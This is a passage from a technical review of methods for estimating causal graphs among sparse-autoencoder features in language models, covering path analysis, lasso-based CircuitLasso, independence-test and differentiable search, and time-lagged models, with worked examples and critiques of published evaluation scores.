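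If the errors are also independent of one another, each equation is an ordinary regression of one feature on the features of earlier layers. *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Shojaie and Michailidis, 2009) shows that when the order of the variables is known, estimating the graph splits into separate regressions, one for each variable after the first, which a researcher can run in parallel. The researcher doesn't need to know which earlier features are the true causes, because with enough data the coefficients of the others approach zero.

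The regression must exclude features from later layers. Suppose the truth is a chain A → B → C with standardised coefficients 0.60 and 0.50, so that A and C correlate at 0.30. Regressing B on A gives the correct 0.60. Adding C as a predictor lowers the coefficient of A to (0.60 − 0.50 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.49, because C contains some of the same information about B. Pearl derives this bias in general form and relates it to case-control studies in medicine, where researchers choose their subjects by outcome.

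### Three features and two models

Let A, B and C now be standardised features from three successive layers, with correlations of 0.60 between A and B, 0.50 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C. Assume at first that the errors are independent.

In a chain A → B → C, each feature after the first has one cause. With one standardised predictor, the regression coefficient equals the correlation, so the path coefficients are 0.60 and 0.50. Only one path joins A and C, so the tracing rule gives an implied correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, but their correlation in the recordings is 0.50.

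The second model adds an arrow A → C. B still has only one cause, so A → B stays at 0.60, but C now has two causes that correlate with each other. Write b for B → C and a for A → C. The tracing rule gives

b + 0.60a = 0.50 (the correlation of B and C)

a + 0.60b = 0.50 (the correlation of A and C)

Solving for b gives (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.20 / 0.64 = 0.3125. By symmetry a is also 0.3125. The total effect of A on C is 0.3125 + 0.60 × 0.3125 = 0.50, compared with 0.30 in the chain.

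| | Observed | Chain | Chain plus A → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of A and C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient B → C | | 0.50 | 0.3125 |
| Coefficient A → C | | none | 0.3125 |
| Error variance of C | | 0.75 | 0.6875 |

The larger model matches all three correlations because it has three coefficients to fit them, so the match is little evidence for the model. A test of fit is needed to judge whether the chain's miss of 0.20 is too large to be chance, and the result will depend on the number of prompts. Until then, using either 0.50 or 0.3125 as the coefficient from B to C assumes a choice between the models that these calculations don't justify.

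### What the error term stands for

Pearl defines the error term as everything left out of the equation that helps determine the variable. In a study of birth weights, that includes a great deal of chance. A language model's forward pass involves no chance, but its features still never fit a linear equation exactly. Naiyu Yin and colleagues, who fit path models to SAE features in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, therefore call the term "linearization error" and attribute it to features outside the graph, the SAE's reconstruction error and the network's nonlinearity.

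All the variation comes from the choice of prompts, because on a single prompt each feature has one value at each token and no covariance exists. Suppose a later feature equals max(0, x − 1), where x is an earlier feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three prompts. The later feature is then 0, 0 and 1. The best straight line has a slope of 0.5 and leaves errors of 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6. Like all least-squares errors, these are uncorrelated with x, but x determines them completely. On three other prompts, where x is 2, 3 and 4, the slope is 1 and there is no error.

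In a transformer, the errors of different features are unlikely to be independent. If the graph omits an early feature, the residual stream still carries it to every later layer, where it can influence two features that the graph includes. Information that one layer's dictionary misses is often still in the stream at the next layer, whose dictionary may miss it too. Each block also normalises the stream before reading it, so the features on a token depend on a common scaling factor.

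Chen and Pearl draw such a hidden common cause as a two-headed arrow between the features whose errors it links. Drton works out what it does to a coefficient. If C has one predictor B, then regression gives the true effect plus ψ / Var(B), where ψ is the covariance of the two errors. With A in the regression as well, the divisor is the part of B's variance that A does not predict. In the three-feature data that part is 0.64, so

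0.3125 = true effect of B on C + ψ / 0.64

If an omitted feature contributes a covariance of 0.20, the true effect of B on C is zero, and ablating B would leave C unchanged even though the regression coefficient is as large as before. Pearl notes that when the model includes both an arrow A → C and correlated errors, the data cannot determine the effect of B on C.

A researcher can recover the effect of B on C by removing the arrow A → C, which assumes that A influences C only through B. The correlation of A and C, 0.50, is then 0.60 times the effect of B on C, so that effect is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Drton's example uses the tobacco tax rate to estimate the effect of smoking on birth weight, assuming that the tax affects birth weight only through smoking.

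| Assumptions | B → C | A → C | Covariance of the errors of B and C | Matches all three correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, independent errors | 0.50 | none | 0 | No |
| Chain plus A → C, independent errors | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0 | Yes |
| Chain, hidden cause of B and C | 0.83 | none | −0.33 | Yes |
| A → B and A → C only, hidden cause of B and C | none | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |

Three of these models reproduce the correlations perfectly, but their effects of B on C range from zero to 0.83. More prompts would not help distinguish between them.

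Some statistical methods also try to infer the hidden variables. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, write that the assumption of no hidden variables "hardly holds in many real-world scenarios", and they search for graphs that include them. Their guarantee requires the measured variables to be effects of the hidden ones, with at least twice as many measured effects as hidden variables in each group. This requirement suits SAE features less well than it suits a questionnaire whose answers reflect a few underlying traits, because the aim with SAE features is to learn how the measured features act on one another.

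### Penalties and what they do to coefficients

A real dictionary also has far more possible arrows than anyone has data to estimate. Two layers of 16,384 features each allow about 268 million arrows. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses one such dictionary for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so there would be about 6.7 billion arrows between adjacent layers alone. Each regression would have 16,384 predictors, and with fewer prompts than that, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly. Ordinary regression gives no reason to prefer one of them.

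The standard remedy is the *lasso*, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. It is the same L1 penalty that keeps activations sparse in some SAEs. For a standardised feature y, the lasso minimises

½ × (mean squared error in predicting y) + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

With one standardised predictor and a positive correlation, the lasso coefficient is the correlation minus λ, or zero if λ is larger. The exact zeros make the lasso useful for drawing graphs, but the nonzero coefficients are too small. With λ = 0.1, the coefficient for A → B in the three-feature data falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The coefficients for the arrows into C, a and b, solve b + 0.60a = 0.40 and a + 0.60b = 0.40, so both fall from 0.3125 to 0.25.

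The distortion can be much worse when effects cancel. In the earlier example with C = 0.5B − A + v, the standardised coefficients are 1.00 for B → C and −0.89 for A → C, but the correlations of B and A with C are only 0.20 and 0. With λ = 0.1, which looks like a mild penalty, the lasso shrinks the B → C coefficient to 0.10 and removes A → C, one of the strongest arrows in the graph. Reducing λ to 0.01 gives coefficients of 0.91 and −0.80, but in a large graph it would also let in many spurious arrows.

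The lasso can also drop one of two highly correlated features, so a missing arrow is poor evidence that a feature has no effect. Suppose B₁ and B₂ correlate with each other at 0.99 and with C at 0.50 and 0.49, respectively. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives B₁ a coefficient of 0.40 and B₂ a coefficient of zero. If the correlations with C are swapped on a second set of prompts, the arrow starts at B₂ instead. If the two features are exact duplicates, any split of the 0.40 between them gives the same loss, and the split the solver returns depends on its starting point.

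Shojaie and Michailidis prove that the lasso finds the true graph only under stringent conditions, even when the order of the variables is known. They show that the *adaptive lasso* needs milder conditions. It first estimates each coefficient, then penalises the small ones more heavily. In its simplest version, an arrow first estimated at 0.25 gets a penalty weight of 4, and one estimated at 0.05 gets a weight of 20. One can also select arrows with the lasso and re-estimate them by ordinary regression, which restores the 0.3125 in the example. Neither method helps with a hidden common cause, and both proofs assume that the errors are independent.

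### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, applies the lasso to a whole network. *CircuitLasso* records N components (neurons or features) on M prompts in a matrix X and minimises

‖X − **A**ᵀX‖² + λ‖**A**‖₁

subject to **A** having no loops. The first term is the squared prediction error over all components and prompts, and the second is the penalty. Searching over loop-free graphs is hard, so Yin and colleagues set every entry of **A** that would run backward or within a location to zero and keep it there. What remains is a set of lasso problems that a standard solver can handle.

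For SAE features, they simplify further by solving a separate problem for each pair of layers. They minimise ‖Z₂ − **A**₁₂ᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖**A**₁₂‖₁, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer, and **A**₁₂ represents the arrows between them. If the layers are not adjacent, the regression does not control for the layers in between. In the three-feature data, regressing C on A alone would give 0.50 before the penalty, rather than 0.3125. Even adjacent layers present a difficulty, because the method averages each feature's activation over all the tokens of a prompt, which discards word order.

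#### Cost and accuracy

The main method compared with CircuitLasso is EAP-ig (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients to estimate what each connection contributes to the output. EAP-ig needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. CircuitLasso needs one forward pass, followed by a regression whose computation grows as ML(L − 1)d² / (2√ε), where L is the number of locations in the network, d is the width of each, and ε is the permitted distance from the best solution.

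Yin and colleagues derive the prompt length above which CircuitLasso takes less compute. For short prompts it is L(L − 1) / (24S(2 + f)√ε) tokens, where L is the number of locations, S is the number of blocks and f is the ratio of the MLP's width to the stream's. In a 12-block model with f = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the threshold is about 8 tokens for 12 locations and 32 for 24. These thresholds are approximate because the derivation treats rough operation counts as exact. The derivation also covers neurons rather than features, and moving from GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions to a dictionary of 32,768 features multiplies d² by about 1,800.

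They tested accuracy on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose builders know the correct circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and one real task, indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of wrong arrows plus the number of missing ones.

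| Method | Mean SHD, 17 tasks | Seconds per task | Missing arrows, 16 synthetic tasks | Wrong arrows, 16 synthetic tasks | Share of true arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 40% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49% |
| EAP (without integrated gradients) | 3.61 | 33.7 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 30% |

CircuitLasso matches EAP-ig exactly on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks and takes a third of the time. A nonlinear version does slightly better, with a mean SHD of 2.84, but takes 3.7 times as long as the linear one. Yin and colleagues claim "efficiency at parity of accuracy", which seems fair given these numbers.

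The accuracy is modest, though, and matching the best existing method is a limited result if that method finds half of the arrows. The synthetic circuits have 3.3 arrows on average, so a method that returned no arrows would have a mean SHD of 3.3. CircuitLasso scores about 2.4, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso does worse than an empty graph on three of the tasks. On the real task, the published means imply an SHD of about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig and about 12 for plain EAP, so EAP does best there.

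For this test, Yin and colleagues pooled the original prompts with the altered versions that EAP-ig uses for comparison. The altered prompts vary what the circuit responds to, which probably makes its arrows easier to detect than they would be on arbitrary sentences.

#### Features of grammatical sentences

The case study on SAE features uses GPT-2 small and the 8,551 training sentences of CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences that linguists labelled as acceptable or not. Yin and colleagues fitted arrows between consecutive layers and from the last layer to the label. They then started from last-layer features with large coefficients and traced the largest coefficients backward.

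Many of the resulting paths make sense. A feature for words ending in "-self" has a counterpart in each of layers 8 to 12. The one in layer 11 responds only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responds to other forms. Yin and colleagues checked a feature's label by changing single words. In "He said that himself was hungry", the layer-12 feature has an activation of 1.35 on "himself", and replacing the word with "him" or "he" reduces it to zero. This confirms what the feature responds to, but it does not test any of the arrows between features.

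They themselves call one of the arrows spurious. It runs from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, and they attribute it to the two concepts occurring in the same sentences. The order of computation, which averaging over tokens hides, supports them. In the sentence above, "hungry" comes after "himself", and attention never carries information to earlier tokens, so a hunger feature on "hungry" cannot have influenced anything on "himself".

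Averaging also makes sentence length a common cause of the features' values. The "-self" feature has an activation of 1.53 on one word in both "Kiss himself." and "This list includes my name on itself." Its average is 0.31 in the first sentence and 0.17 in the second because the second is longer. Sentence length has the same effect on the average of every feature that is active on a single word, so such features will correlate even if they aren't connected in the model.

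Another arrow runs from a feature for eating to one for hunger. Yin and colleagues describe it as anti-causal because people are hungry before they eat. That seems to confuse causes in the world with causes in the model's computation. The arrow concerns the computation, and a mention of food can lead a model to represent hunger.

The arrows into the label need the most caution. GPT-2 does not output a judgement of grammaticality, so these arrows describe a classifier that the researchers trained on its features. That classifier reaches 95.7% accuracy on the training sentences and 72.8% on the test sentences. With the strongest penalty they tried, which shrinks the coefficients almost to zero, test accuracy is still 69.1%, presumably because the classifier calls nearly every sentence acceptable. The features therefore add less than four points. The chosen penalty is also light, leaving about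 14% of the coefficients, or some 4,600, above 0.41 in absolute value.

The ranking of features is also flawed. The solver standardises the predictors but then converts the coefficients back to raw units, and Yin and colleagues rank features by these raw coefficients. A feature with small average activations can therefore rank high just because of its scale. When they explain a single prompt, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's activation, which removes the problem, but the published graphs rank features by the raw coefficients.

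#### Removing a gender cue

A last experiment tests whether the selected features are useful. The Bias in Bios dataset contains short professional biographies, and the task is to predict the profession. In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender. In the test set, gender and profession are independent. Yin and colleagues trained a sparse classifier on the SAE features of one layer, inspected the features with the largest coefficients, and set those that tracked gender to zero. They compared the result with SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues that uses interventions to find such features and then removes them.

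| Accuracy on the profession | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Linear probe on the same SAE features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| SHIFT, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, classifier retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Seconds, SHIFT / CircuitLasso (no retraining) | 258 / 37 | 371 / 47 | 908 / 107 |

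CircuitLasso is seven to eight times as fast as SHIFT and slightly more accurate. On the Gemma models, most of the improvement comes from retraining the classifier after the gender features are removed. The times exclude the hours a person spends inspecting features, which both methods require. The experiment includes only arrows from one layer's features to a label, not arrows between features, and Yin and colleagues say it is not a test of multilayer circuits. The speed advantage on SAE features was therefore measured on a much smaller problem than estimating a feature graph.

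#### A surrogate for the network

Yin and colleagues describe their equation as a *surrogate*, a simpler stand-in for the nonlinear network, and do not claim to have estimated a true structural equation model. They concede that a strict model would need independent errors, no hidden common causes and correct linear equations, and that none of these conditions holds exactly. They want a "dependency skeleton" from it, a list of which components depend on which. They use the size of a coefficient only to rank arrows, and warn readers not to treat it as an exact causal effect.

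They also argue that the skeleton is conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their origin. That is true of weak dependencies, but a hidden common cause can produce a strong one. In the three-feature data, the penalty keeps an arrow of 0.3125 with no effect behind it, just as it would keep a genuine arrow of the same size. Leaving out the strengths does not solve this, since an arrow's presence is as much a causal claim as its coefficient. The skeleton is better used as a shortlist of arrows to test by intervention, and it takes only 16 seconds per task to produce.

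The methods above take trained dictionaries as given and then estimate the links between their features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training the features and links together. Training starts at the last layer, with features that preserve the model's output distribution, and works backward, with each layer's features trained to predict those of the layer after it. This should reduce the number of features that help with reconstruction but have no effect on later layers. Common causes remain a problem, because a feature can predict another in the next layer very well without influencing it.

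## Inferring the direction of arrows from activations

CircuitLasso sets the direction of arrows by layer order, excluding any arrow from a later layer to an earlier one. This works as long as the features come from different layers of the same forward pass. Many researchers record features in other ways and must infer the direction from the data or from another kind of ordering.

### When layer order settles the direction

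Features in the same layer cannot influence one another within a forward pass, so an arrow in either direction between two of them on the same token misrepresents the computation. Such features can still correlate strongly, because earlier features drive both or because the same texts activate both.

When two features are on different tokens, though, the information the earlier token's feature represents may already be in the residual stream a few layers below, and attention can carry it from there to the later token. Token order then gives the arrow's direction, and the arrow represents a path through lower layers that the graph omits.

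Summing a feature's activations over a passage discards token order. Suppose a researcher computes separate sums for a negation feature and a question feature, both from layer 12, over each passage. In some passages the negation comes first and changes how the model processes the question, and in others the question comes first. Each direction is right for some passages, but a graph without loops can include only one. Sums of features from different layers are safer, because layer 12 cannot influence a layer-8 feature in the same forward pass.

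Layer order also fails to determine the direction of arrows when a researcher follows features over several responses and each response becomes part of the next prompt. Late-layer features in one response can then affect early-layer features in the next through the text, so the direction has to come from the order of the responses. For example, feature A in response 3 can influence feature B in response 4, which can influence A in response 5. This creates no cycle in the graph as long as each feature has a separate node for each response.

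### Observational equivalence

Two causal graphs are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same correlations, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. A chain and its reversal are the standard example. The earlier chain A → B → C has standardised coefficients of 0.60 and 0.50, so A and C have a correlation of 0.30. The reversed chain, with 0.50 on C → B and 0.60 on B → A, implies the same three correlations, and so does a graph in which B causes both A and C.

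| Graph | A and B | B and C | A and C | A and C at a fixed value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A ← B → C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A → B ← C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.43 |

The last column gives the partial correlation, the correlation between A and C among prompts with the same value of B. For the first three graphs it is (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0. In the bottom row, B is a collider. A and C are unrelated overall, but among prompts with the same B, a high A tends to go with a low C. In a table like this, only colliders give information about direction. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two loop-free graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of features and have the same colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow.

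Layer order identifies the chain A → B → C among the three equivalent graphs if A, B and C come from layers 1, 2 and 3, but it does not identify any of them if all three come from the same layer.

Activations contain more information than their correlations, though. Suppose A and an independent error u are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and B = A + u. Regressing B on A leaves the error u, which is independent of A. Regressing A on B gives a slope of 0.5 and leaves an error that is 0 when B is −2 or 2, and either −1 or 1 when B is 0. This error is uncorrelated with B but still depends on it, which shows that the regression runs the wrong way. If A and u were normally distributed, both errors would be independent of their predictors, and the regressions would not reveal the direction. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues based a search method called LiNGAM on this asymmetry in 2006.

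The idea looks promising for feature activations, which are far from normal because most of them are zero, but it also needs the linear equation to be right. In the earlier example of max(0, x − 1), the error depends on x even in the correct direction, so comparing the two regressions may favour either direction.

Most search methods also assume that the features have no hidden common cause and that no paths cancel exactly. Statisticians call the second assumption *faithfulness*, but interpretability researchers use that word for how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the parts in the graph are left working. Both assumptions are doubtful in a transformer, because the residual stream persists across layers and some components cancel the effects of others.

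### Search by independence tests

*Constraint-based* search looks for pairs of features that are independent and works out which graphs could produce that pattern. The best-known version is the PC algorithm of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Join every pair of features by a line without a direction.
2. Delete the line between any two features that do not correlate. Then delete the line between any two whose correlation disappears at fixed values of one neighbouring feature, then of two, and so on. For each deleted line, note which features the successful test held fixed.
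3. Find every triple in which lines join A to B and B to C but not A to C. If the test that separated A from C did not hold B fixed, make B a collider.
4. Give a direction to any remaining line whose other direction would create a new collider or a loop.

For the chain in the table, the search deletes the line between A and C after holding B fixed, and returns A – B – C with no arrowheads. For the collider, it returns A → B ← C. For the three-feature data used earlier, with correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50, the partial correlation of A and C given B is 0.29. The search then deletes no lines and returns a triangle with no arrowheads.

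A cancellation can make the search reverse one true arrow as well as lose another. In the example where C = 0.5B − A + v, A and C do not correlate, so the search deletes the line between them in the first round, before holding any other variable fixed. B then looks like a collider, so the search draws an arrow from C to B, the reverse of the true one.

The tests also need a lot of data. With 300 prompts, a correlation below about 0.11 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Testing 64 features means testing 2,016 pairs, and even if no pair were related, about 100 would appear correlated in the first round. A researcher who knows which layer each feature comes from can rule out arrows from later layers to earlier ones, and then needs the tests only to determine which arrows exist.

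### Differentiable search and the role of variance

The number of sets to hold fixed grows very quickly with the number of features. *Differentiable* search avoids the tests by treating the graph as a matrix of coefficients and adjusting them all at once by gradient descent, as in training a network. The difficulty is to keep out loops. NOTEARS, a method that Xun Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, does so with the penalty

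h(**A**) = tr(exp(**A** ∘ **A**)) − N

where **A** ∘ **A** is the path matrix with every coefficient squared, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and N is the number of features. The exponential is a sum of powers of the matrix. The diagonal of the kth power adds up the products of squared coefficients around every closed route of k arrows, so h is zero if the graph has no loops and positive if it has any. For two features with coefficients a and b in opposite directions, h is about (ab)². That gives 0.063 when both coefficients are 0.5, and exactly 0 when either is 0.

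The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from small coefficients in both directions between every pair.
2. Add up the squared error in predicting each feature from the others, an L1 penalty on the coefficients and a multiple of h.
3. Change all the coefficients slightly so that the total falls, and repeat.
4. Increase the weight on h until the loops have almost gone, and delete the coefficients that are close to zero.

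These steps don't include a search for colliders. The direction between two features depends on the squared error, which in turn depends on their variances. In the earlier example, B = 2A + u, and A and B have variances of 1 and 5. The total error of a graph is the variance of the feature without a cause plus the error variance of the other feature.

| Scale | Total error of A → B | Total error of B → A | Preferred |
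|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | A → B |
| B divided by 10 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | B → A |
| Both standardised | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | Neither |

Dividing B by 10 reverses the inferred arrow without changing what causes what, because with two features the search always puts the one with the smaller variance first. Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald drew attention to this problem in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). In the simulated data commonly used to test these methods, variance tends to grow along the arrows, because each variable adds its own error to what it receives. Sorting the variables by variance and then running regressions did about as well as the differentiable methods, whose advantage largely disappeared after the data was standardised.

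The scale of an SAE feature is arbitrary, and its variance also depends on how often it is active. A feature with an activation of 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.09, which rises to 0.24 if the feature is active on 40% of prompts. A search on raw activations therefore tends to make rare features the causes of common ones. Standardising removes this bias, but the search then can't choose between equivalent graphs if it uses only correlations.

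### Search over time

*Lagged* search takes the direction from time. It needs a series of measurements, such as a feature's activation in each of a model's successive responses. The PCMCI family of methods, which Jakob Runge and colleagues developed for climate data, works in two stages:

1. List all features at earlier steps as possible causes of a feature at step t. Delete those whose association with it disappears at fixed values of the strongest other candidates.
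2. Test each remaining link from A at step t − 1 to B at step t again, while holding fixed the other likely causes of B and the likely causes of A.

The second stage matters because features often persist. If A and B both drift slowly over the steps, they can correlate for a long stretch even if neither influences the other. Controlling for each feature's own past removes most of that correlation.

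Time order rules out backward arrows but not hidden common causes. If an unmeasured feature raises A one step later and B two steps later, A will predict B without influencing it. J-PCMCI+, by Wiebke Günther, Urmi Ninad and Jakob Runge (2023), combines series recorded under different conditions and can allow for hidden causes only if they stay constant within a series or are the same in every series.

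### Causal Concept Graphs

In March 2026, Meherab and colleagues published graphs for GPT-2 Medium that they had estimated by differentiable search. They gave the model questions from ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). They trained a dictionary of 256 features on the averaged layer-12 activations, with exactly 13 features active per example, then fitted a separate graph for each dataset using the 64 most often active features.

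They used only 300 examples per dataset. A dictionary of this size has about 524,000 weights, more than the 307,200 numbers in 300 vectors of 1,024 entries. It is also unclear how much of each logic puzzle the model read, because the average word count of the LogiQA prompts is close to zero. They attribute this to the dataset storing its context in separate fields.

With **Z** for the matrix of activations, one row per example, they minimise

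‖**Z** − **ZA**‖² + 0.02‖**A**‖₁ + 0.05h(**A**)

The formula for h comes from NOTEARS, though they call it the DAGMA penalty; DAGMA uses the logarithm of a determinant. The equation uses activations on their original scale, so the variances of the features can determine which way the arrows point. It also has no intercept, which creates arrows between unrelated features unless the activations average zero. Suppose two independent features each have an activation of 1 on 20% of examples and 0 on the rest. They are active together on 4%, so regressing one on the other without an intercept gives a coefficient of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 instead of 0.

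The finished graphs may also contain loops. The penalty h ends between 0.00051 and 0.00057, which Meherab and colleagues describe as effectively zero. But a loop between two features with a coefficient of 0.15 in each direction would give h ≈ 0.0005, and their evaluation counts any coefficient above 0.01 as an arrow.

#### The fidelity score

Their main result is a *Causal Fidelity Score* of 5.65 for features chosen from the graph, compared with 1.03 for random features. To compute it, they set the activations of feature i to zero in **Z**, recompute the predictions **ZA**, and measure the average change in the predictions for the features that i points to. Only the terms that contain feature i change, so the result simplifies to

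Δ(i) = (sum of feature i's activations over all examples) × (average coefficient on its outgoing arrows)

The ablation takes place inside the fitted equations, without running GPT-2 again, so the matrices **Z** and **A** already determine its result. If a feature's activations sum to 100 and its two outgoing arrows have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, then Δ is 20, regardless of what the feature does in GPT-2. Arrows with negative coefficients don't count.

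The score pairs each of the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows with a random feature. It divides the first feature's Δ by the random feature's, caps the ratio at 10 and averages the 20 ratios. If the random feature has no outgoing arrows, its Δ is zero and the formula divides by 0.001 instead, so the ratio reaches the cap for almost any first feature. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that this happens often. If it happened in half the pairs, those pairs would contribute 5 to the average, and the others would need an average ratio of only 1.3 for a score of 5.65.

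They call the reported score a lower bound because of the cap. But when the effect in the denominator is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the capped value can't be a lower bound on it. They suggest sampling only random features with at least one outgoing arrow, which would fix this part of the problem.

The random baseline is also hard to explain. The published value is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, even though each dataset has its own graph. If half the features had no outgoing arrows, comparing random features with other random features by the same formula would give an average of at least 2.75, because a quarter of the pairs would reach the cap of 10 and another quarter would average at least 1.

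With the same fitted matrix, choosing features by variance gives a score of 3.38, and choosing them by activation size gives 2.48. Without the loop penalty, the score for features chosen by the graph falls to 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the same matrix both selects the features and determines their effects, and fitting and evaluation use the same 300 examples, so the score can't show whether the order is right.

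A real ablation at layer 12 would not produce the predicted changes either. Subtracting feature i's direction from the activation vector changes another layer-12 feature only to the extent that the direction overlaps with that feature's encoder row, and this overlap is a property of the dictionary. The effects on the model's computation would appear in later layers. The graphs may still roughly show which concepts occur together in each set of questions.

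### Delayed and same-token relations

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, keep the tokens in order and train the features and arrows together. For the activation vector h(t) of one layer at token t, their model is

h(t) = W_dec z(t)

zᵢ(t) = Σ_τ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ(τ) zⱼ(t − τ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + εᵢ(t)

The coefficient Bᵢⱼ(τ) is the effect of feature j on feature i after a delay of τ tokens, and Mᵢⱼ is the effect within the same token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute values of the errors ε and all the coefficients. The method also requires **M** to have zeros on and above its diagonal, which rules out loops within a single token. Training can assign any concept to any position in the list of features, so this constraint does not fix the direction between any two concepts in advance.

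#### What the data can determine

Learning the features as well as the arrows makes equivalence a bigger problem. Suppose the activations come from two features with directions d₁ and d₂ and no same-token arrow. Now replace the second feature's activation with z₂ + 0.5z₁ and the first feature's direction with d₁ − 0.5d₂. The activation vector is the same as before, since

z₁(d₁ − 0.5d₂) + (z₂ + 0.5z₁)d₂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

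but the model now has an arrow with a coefficient of 0.5 from the first feature to the second. So a same-token arrow may only reflect the choice of directions. A model is *identifiable* if the data rule out such alternatives, apart from changes in the order and scale of the features.

In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, Song and colleagues give four conditions:

- The errors are independent of one another and across tokens.
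- The dictionary has no more features than the activation has dimensions, no direction is a combination of the others, and the matrix of effects at the longest delay is invertible.
- The process is stable, so that a disturbance dies away over later tokens.
- At most one of the errors follows a normal distribution.

These conditions determine the errors, up to order and sign, but not the features. Each feature is also unique, up to order and scale, if every feature with same-token effects affects at least one feature that no other feature affects on the same token, and the fit favours sparse arrows. A weaker alternative allows same-token arrows only within groups of features, but then the data determine only the groups.

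Some of these conditions are unlikely to hold for a language model. The main examples use a dictionary of 3,072 features for Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. That is four times as many features as the proof allows, so the guarantee does not cover the published arrows. The invertibility condition would also require every feature to have a cause exactly 20 tokens back, the longest delay, because an invertible matrix has no row of zeros.

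Another version of the paper based its guarantee on a theorem about nonlinear models. The appendix of the NeurIPS version shows that this argument fails for linear models. The argument requires a matrix whose rank equals the number of features plus the number of same-token links, but in a linear model the rank cannot exceed the number of features, so even one same-token link breaks the proof.

#### Synthetic and real results

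On synthetic data with three features, the method recovered both the delayed and the same-token arrows. The matrices in this test violate the stability condition, but that hardly matters over only two time steps. In larger tests with up to 1,024 features, the recovered features correlated with the true ones at about 0.9 on average. The reported results for these tests don't include how many arrows were correct. Of two earlier methods, one ran out of memory above 200 features and the other could not scale beyond 16.

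In a test on real text, Song and colleagues chose pairs of concepts that ought to be linked, such as "appeals" and "affirmed" in legal judgments. They divided each pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients in the matrix and compared the result with that of a regression on the features of an ordinary SAE.

| Text | Their method | SAE plus regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
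| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The definition of the score favours their method. The method uses a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero, which shrinks the standard deviation the score divides by, while the regression they describe has no penalty. In a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with a single nonzero coefficient, that coefficient would score about 3,072, however small it was.

One published delayed arrow runs from words for official matters, such as "senate", to formal verbs, such as "deny" (0.99), and another runs from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them (0.81). The same-token arrows are weaker. They include one from HTML tags and other formatting signals to the content around them (0.16) and one from months to full dates (0.02).

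The text itself could also explain the delayed arrows. The word "affirmed" alone can activate its feature, and the writer of the judgment put "appeals" earlier in the same text. The text is therefore a common cause of both features, and they would be linked even if the model processed every word separately. A researcher could test this by replacing "appeals" with another word, keeping "affirmed", and checking whether the later feature changes. The same-token arrows join features of a single vector, and Song and colleagues describe them as constraints on which concepts occur together or exclude each other.

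The labels are another weak point. Feature 2592 is labeled as a court's location, "research", "magazine" or "module", depending on the arrow. Feature 1124 is an objective adjective in one arrow and a label for text encoding in another. Either these features respond to several unrelated things, or the researchers fitted each label to the arrow they wanted to explain.

### Symptom features followed across responses

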